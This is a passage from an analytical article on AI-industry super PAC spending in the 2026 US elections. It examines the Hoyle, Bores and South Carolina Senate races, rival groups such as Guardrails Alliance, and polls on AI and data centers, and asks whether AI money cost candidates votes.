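Janelle Bynum, a Democrat in the neighboring 5th District, increased her margin by over twice as much as Hoyle did. Bynum had won by a little under three points in 2024. By the morning after the 2026 election, she led her main opponent 54 percent to 43.8 percent (Madsen, 2026, *U.S. Rep. Janelle Bynum Declares Triumph in Oregon’s Congressional District 5*), a gain of more than seven points in her margin.

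Incumbency is a likelier explanation for the difference of about four points than any harm from Leading the Future's support. Bynum unseated a Republican incumbent, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, in 2024 and ran as the incumbent herself in 2026, so the advantage of incumbency moved from the Republicans to her party. Hoyle was the incumbent in both elections and faced the same opponent, so she could not expect a similar gain.

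The figures are also imprecise. Hoyle's election-night shares are rounded to whole numbers, so her lead could have been anywhere from about 10 to 12 points, and the Bynum count is from the next morning. The candidates in Hoyle's race had also changed. Bahlen ran as a Libertarian in 2024 but as a Democrat in the 2026 primary, and his former supporters had to choose someone else in November.

National politics favored Democrats in 2026. OPB's *5 takeaways for Oregon and Washington after Tuesday’s election* (2026) reported that a national "Blue Wave" seemed to have held in southwest Washington and that Democrats appeared to have kept Oregon's governorship. *Hoyle leading DeSpain in 4th Congressional District rematch* (Botkin, 2026) reported that Oregon's five other House incumbents were also leading on election night. Comparing Hoyle with Bynum removes only the part of the national swing that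 their districts shared, and a swing is rarely the same everywhere. Bynum's district includes Bend and some of Portland's suburbs, while Hoyle's includes two university cities and a long stretch of rural coast.

DeSpain's other attacks make it even harder to isolate the effect of AI money. She repeatedly called Hoyle corrupt and a career politician. She cited Hoyle's late disclosure of stock trades in 2025, as well as donations from La Mota, a cannabis company involved in a scandal. La Mota had given money to many prominent Oregon Democrats, including Hoyle when she was labor commissioner. DeSpain also referred to Hoyle's "continued political corruption" in her press release about AI money. A voter who decided that Hoyle was too close to rich donors could have been thinking of any or all of these.

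The La Mota controversy was already public before the 2024 election, so it may have affected Hoyle's margin in both years. The stock-trading violation and the AI money were both new in 2026, but the change in her margin is not enough to determine whether either mattered, or which mattered more. The candidates also disagreed about Trump, the war with Iran, health care cuts, immigration and homelessness. OPB's election-night report covered those subjects along with La Mota and the stock trades, but did not mention AI.

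## What the 2026 elections showed about AI-industry money

Hoyle's margin alone can't show whether AI money costs a candidate votes, because too much else affected her race. The national record offers more cases. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That was less than 1 percent of spending on political advertising for the midterms, which had passed $11 billion by the eve of the election (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). But more than a quarter of the AI groups' money went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan.

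### The Alex Bores race

Alex Bores represented Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly, where he sponsored the RAISE Act, a law that requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. He ran to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th District, and Leading the Future made him its main target.

By March, the group's network had spent $1.95 million on ads attacking Bores, more than three times what other groups had spent supporting him. *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported a poll that Public First Action had shared with Transformer. Bores had 20 percent, Assembly member Micah Lasher 19, Jack Schlossberg 18 and the lawyer George Conway 13. The poll came from a group that supported Bores, and a one-point lead means little, but he was clearly one of the front-runners.

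Spending by Bores's supporters then overtook spending on the attacks. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about Bores. Think Big's ad claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In an ad supporting Bores, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores."

Leading the Future's network spent a total of about $8.1 million against Bores. Estimates of the money spent supporting him range from about $15 million to $19 million, partly because some include a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, while others count only Public First's groups. By any of these estimates, far more AI-related money was spent for Bores than against him. According to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, AdImpact, which tracks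 political advertising, ranked the race as the second most expensive House primary on record.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 percent to Bores's 35. Schlossberg had 11 percent, Nina Schwalbe 7 and Conway 6. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to help Lasher defeat Bores, but both candidates supported AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) listed OpenAI among the night's winners, which is hard to accept given Lasher's positions.

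Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that the spending makes more sense as a warning (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He said Leading the Future wanted to show other politicians what happens to those who push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted to show them that they could count on its help. Neither side got quite the example it wanted, because Bores lost but came close and became nationally known.

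### Whether the attacks helped Bores

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credited the "backlash from their push" with bringing Bores close to winning a seat in Congress. Before the vote, Fortune had similarly judged that the spending seemed to help Bores present himself as the candidate who would regulate a technology many people feared. Bores told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

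The March poll is the best evidence for Calvin's view, since Bores had reached the leading group while spending against him still exceeded spending for him. But serious candidates in crowded races often rise from single digits as voters learn who is running. Bores's later strength is even harder to attribute to the attacks, because by then his allies were also spending heavily.

Bores's defeat doesn't show that the attacks worked, either. Lasher was the favorite and had the support of Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Still, Bores lost by only about four points. If the ads persuaded two voters in a hundred to switch from Bores to Lasher, they decided the race. The ads may have made Bores famous and then led to his defeat, but nobody seems to have published a survey that could settle the question.

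Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin inferred that the group knew it was not responsible for the defeat. The group could equally have believed it was responsible but held back because boasting would be unpopular.

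### How other candidates handled the group's support

Lasher could reject both AI camps easily because neither had spent much to elect him. The same was true of many politicians who renounced Leading the Future after May. The organizers of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, asked politicians to sign a pledge to reject Leading the Future. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists more than 50 organizations in the coalition behind it. The signers included Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York, and two House candidates, Angela Gonzales-Torres in California and Tom Perriello in Virginia.

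None of these five was among the eight House Democrats whose endorsements had drawn attention in April and May. Casar, who proposed a ban on superintelligence, was never likely to get Leading the Future's help. Candidates the group already supported had a harder choice, and none of them seems to have publicly rejected its support by November. Few seem to have publicly thanked it either. Most apparently said as little as possible, as Torres had.

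Gonzales-Torres, who was challenging Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed, said that officials who took the group's money had "sided with those profiting off our pain." Common Dreams reported that Demand Progress, a progressive organization, had launched AI Money Watch, a website that tracked the group's spending.

Some Republicans also attacked the industry's money. In Utah, state legislator Doug Fiefia, who had refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite White House pressure, criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. However, Representative Blake Moore beat a Republican challenger, Karianne Lisonbee, who attacked his position on a huge data center planned for the state. Moore hadn't opposed the project, but he had called for local communities to have a say in managing water and other resources.

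Data centers were a more popular subject for ads than campaign finance. By September, both parties had put millions of dollars into ads attacking data centers, according to Javaid (2026), *Voters are fed up with data centers*. DeSpain's ad against Hoyle also spent more time on land, water and electricity bills than on Leading the Future.

Candidates apparently found it more awkward to talk about regulating the companies that develop AI. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* (2026) said that candidates were avoiding AI, despite broad public support for action, "for fear of unleashing attack ads." If so, the $8 million spent on Bores had an effect on other candidates that a list of wins and losses would not show. But this is one critic's impression, and Lasher and Fiefia both campaigned on AI regulation and won.

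### Guardrails Alliance and other new rivals

In May, Public First was Leading the Future's only large opponent. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for tech workers and unions, joined the opposition in June. Democratic organizers founded the group, which campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) described it as a $5 million group, but that was presumably a target, since the group had less than $400,000 in the bank at the end of June.

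Unlike Public First, Guardrails Alliance made Leading the Future's support a reason to oppose a candidate. In October, it announced $1.2 million of ads against two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Gomez. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Leading the Future had supported all three. Guardrails Alliance also spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, more than Leading the Future's network had spent to help her win the Republican primary in March. Candidates who quietly accepted Leading the Future's help in a primary could now face ads against them in the autumn because of it.

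That risk did not materialize for Hoyle. Guardrails Alliance mocked her on its website but is not known to have bought ads against her, perhaps because ads would have helped a Republican in a year when control of the House was at stake. Gomez's challenger was another progressive, so the group could oppose Gomez without helping a Republican.

Other opponents used different methods. On the day Guardrails Alliance announced its ads, Guardrails Action warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, according to Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026). Later that month, a Democratic super PAC, Tomorrow Together, spent $2.5 million against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026). Both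 senators lost, though Democrats won many other Senate races on election night without such help.

### Leading the Future's change of tactics

Leading the Future's network had spent $23.5 million by late June, according to an OpenSecrets count cited in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It then spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

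Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and Public First together put $50.7 million into the primaries, most of it into competitive races. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge took this as a sign that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout."

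That is plausible, but other factors would produce much the same figures. The Bores race accounted for $21.3 million of the primary spending, and another race like it was unlikely. A few hundred thousand dollars from an AI group can dominate a primary but may make little difference in a close general election, because the parties spend so much. A group that wants allies in Congress also has a reason to prefer safe seats in any year, as Leading the Future did when it supported Hoyle.

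The network's ads show little sign of a change because they avoided AI from the start. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that those from both AI camps often did not mention AI. Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA," while its Republican counterpart praised a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

The group's clearest setback came from inside the industry. Greg Brockman and his wife had promised it $50 million and given half. At the end of September, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the rest because it had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He broke a promise but did not take money back, though some reports described this as withdrawing a donation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim,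 2026) attributed the decision to an intense backlash, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) used internal messages to trace it to pressure from the company's employees.

This cost the group $25 million, far more than its opponents had spent against its candidates. It is good evidence of a backlash among people who build AI, but little evidence of what voters think. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

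### The November results

Leading the Future's candidate lost the competitive general election on which the group spent the most. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline," defeated her.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), from Citation Needed, counts twelve competitive races with crypto or AI super PAC spending that had been decided by the morning after the election. The side the super PACs supported lost nine of them. This record is a poor guide to how AI money did, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million behind the losing side was crypto money in a single race, the Ohio Senate election. Three of the nine losses, in Ohio, Wisconsin and Texas, involved only crypto groups.

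The table shows the other nine of the twelve races, in which AI groups had spent money. All the sums are White's except the one for South Carolina, where her figure was about $4.1 million, including the primary runoff.

| Race | AI group | Spending | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | No |
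| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Yes |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | No |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | No |
| Kansas Senate | Mainly Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | No |
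| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | No |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Yes |

Leading the Future spent money in only two of the twelve races, and in one of them only in the primary. Both of its candidates lost. Alliance for a Better Future, a separate conservative group, backed most of the other losing candidates. Flint, Feely and Gomez, whom Leading the Future also supported, were in races still too close to call that morning.

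In a longer analysis on 13 November, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White kept the main conclusion that, in races where the two industries' money could have made a difference, most of it had gone to losing candidates.

The money may not have caused these losses. Almost everyone on the losing side in the table was a Republican, and Democrats won control of both chambers. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, attributed the results to the war with Iran, rising costs and a rejection of Trump's agenda. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat in a race where White listed no AI spending. Graham might well have lost anyway without Leading the Future's help, or lost by more.

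Party also explains the results better than AI policy does. Fortune found that most Republicans in close races lost, whether their support came from Leading the Future's side or from Public First's side, which wanted stronger rules. Manny Rutinel's win suggests that voters weren't punishing AI money of every kind either. Rutinel, a Democrat who had nearly $1 million from Larsen's AI-focused super PAC in his primary, unseated Evans, whose data center bill Hoyle had cited in September.

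Voters' anger about data centers could still have added to the Democrats' gains, as Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. That anger would be hard to separate from anger about prices, because many people blamed data centers for their electricity bills.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." That overstated the success of its own side, which had also supported Republicans who lost.

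### Counting wins in safe seats

Leading the Future can reasonably argue that it succeeded on its own terms. In July, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its money would go toward "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." The group wants Congress to pass a national framework, and a member from a safe seat has the same vote as one from a swing district. By that standard, it needs enough members who will take its calls and vote its way, whether or not they won close races.

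Its primary record looks strong too. In May, the group spent $1.1 million in Georgia helping two Republicans, Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, win nominations for safe House seats. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* mentioned these wins alongside Hoyle's.

Hoyle's win shows why a list of wins and losses can mislead. The network had won four of its five races in March, or 80 percent, and her primary made it five of six, or 83 percent. If the network had backed ten candidates like her instead of one, its record would have been 14 of 15, or 93 percent, but it would have been no better at changing election outcomes.

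If Hoyle had a 98 percent chance of winning her primary without Think Big's $292,419, the money could have raised her chances by two percentage points at most. The 98 percent figure is an assumption, but it seems reasonable for an incumbent with about 200 times her main opponent's cash. Ten such candidates would win 9.8 primaries on average if the group spent nothing, so ten wins out of ten would be almost no evidence that its ads worked.

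Counting wins and losses also leaves out how much the group spent on each race. Hoyle won and Graham lost, a success rate of 50 percent, but only about 6 percent of the money the group spent on the two races went toward Hoyle's.

The same gap appears in the national figures. White's *Election results*, from election night, covered 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs had spent in the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91 percent), but only 72 percent of their money had gone to the winning side. Fairshake, the largest crypto network, claimed 86 wins in 93 races for the whole cycle. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

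Outside groups sometimes spend heavily on candidates in safe seats. Ritchie Torres had $2.8 million of support from crypto and AI groups, nearly all of it in his primary, and then won a general election that forecasters rated solidly Democratic. White thinks the groups support likely winners both to improve their success rates and to buy or reward loyalty. The spending could serve the second purpose even if the ads changed no votes. Evidence of that would have to come from what members do in Congress, above all on preemption, rather than from election results.

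The Georgia primaries deserve more weight than Hoyle's because the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat without a strong incumbent. A fair test would still compare the group's candidates with similar ones it did not support.

### Polls on AI, data centers and AI money

There is much better evidence that people worry about AI and oppose data centers than that they are reluctant to vote for candidates backed by AI money. Many accounts of a backlash treat all three as the same thing.

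Poll results on AI depend heavily on the question. In an online survey of 1,000 registered voters by RMG Research, which Leading the Future released in May, 52 percent expected AI to have a positive impact and 36 percent a negative one. Among Republicans, 60 percent were positive. But in an NBC News poll two months earlier, 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The May survey's sponsor had an obvious interest in the result, but the questions also differed, and asking about risks may bring different things to mind than asking about impact. In a Gallup survey that Axios cited the same week, only 18 percent of Americans aged 14 to 29, some of them too young to vote, felt hopeful about AI.

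Few people seem to have cared enough about AI for it to decide their vote. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in the Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, Rogelberg reported, even though the survey found it was rising fastest among voters' priorities. Kovacevich said he was not convinced that AI was "a top priority for voters."

Opposition to data centers is stronger and easier to document. The University of Massachusetts Amherst survey in August found that majorities in both parties opposed having one nearby, and in November voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, although such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. Someone can also vote against a data center because of its noise or water use without objecting to AI or to a politician supported by AI investors.

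No public survey or experiment seems to have tested whether learning about AI money makes people less likely to vote for a candidate. Researchers could test this by describing the same candidate to two randomly chosen groups of voters and telling only one group that a super PAC funded by AI investors was buying ads for that candidate. A third group could hear the same about a super PAC funded by another industry, such as pharmaceuticals, to show whether voters object to AI money in particular or to corporate money in general.

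Party loyalty would probably limit any penalty for AI money in a general election. An Oregon Democrat who disliked Leading the Future's support for Hoyle could act on it only by voting for a Republican or a minor candidate, or by skipping that race. In a primary, the same voter could choose another Democrat, so the penalty should be larger there if voters hear about the money in time.
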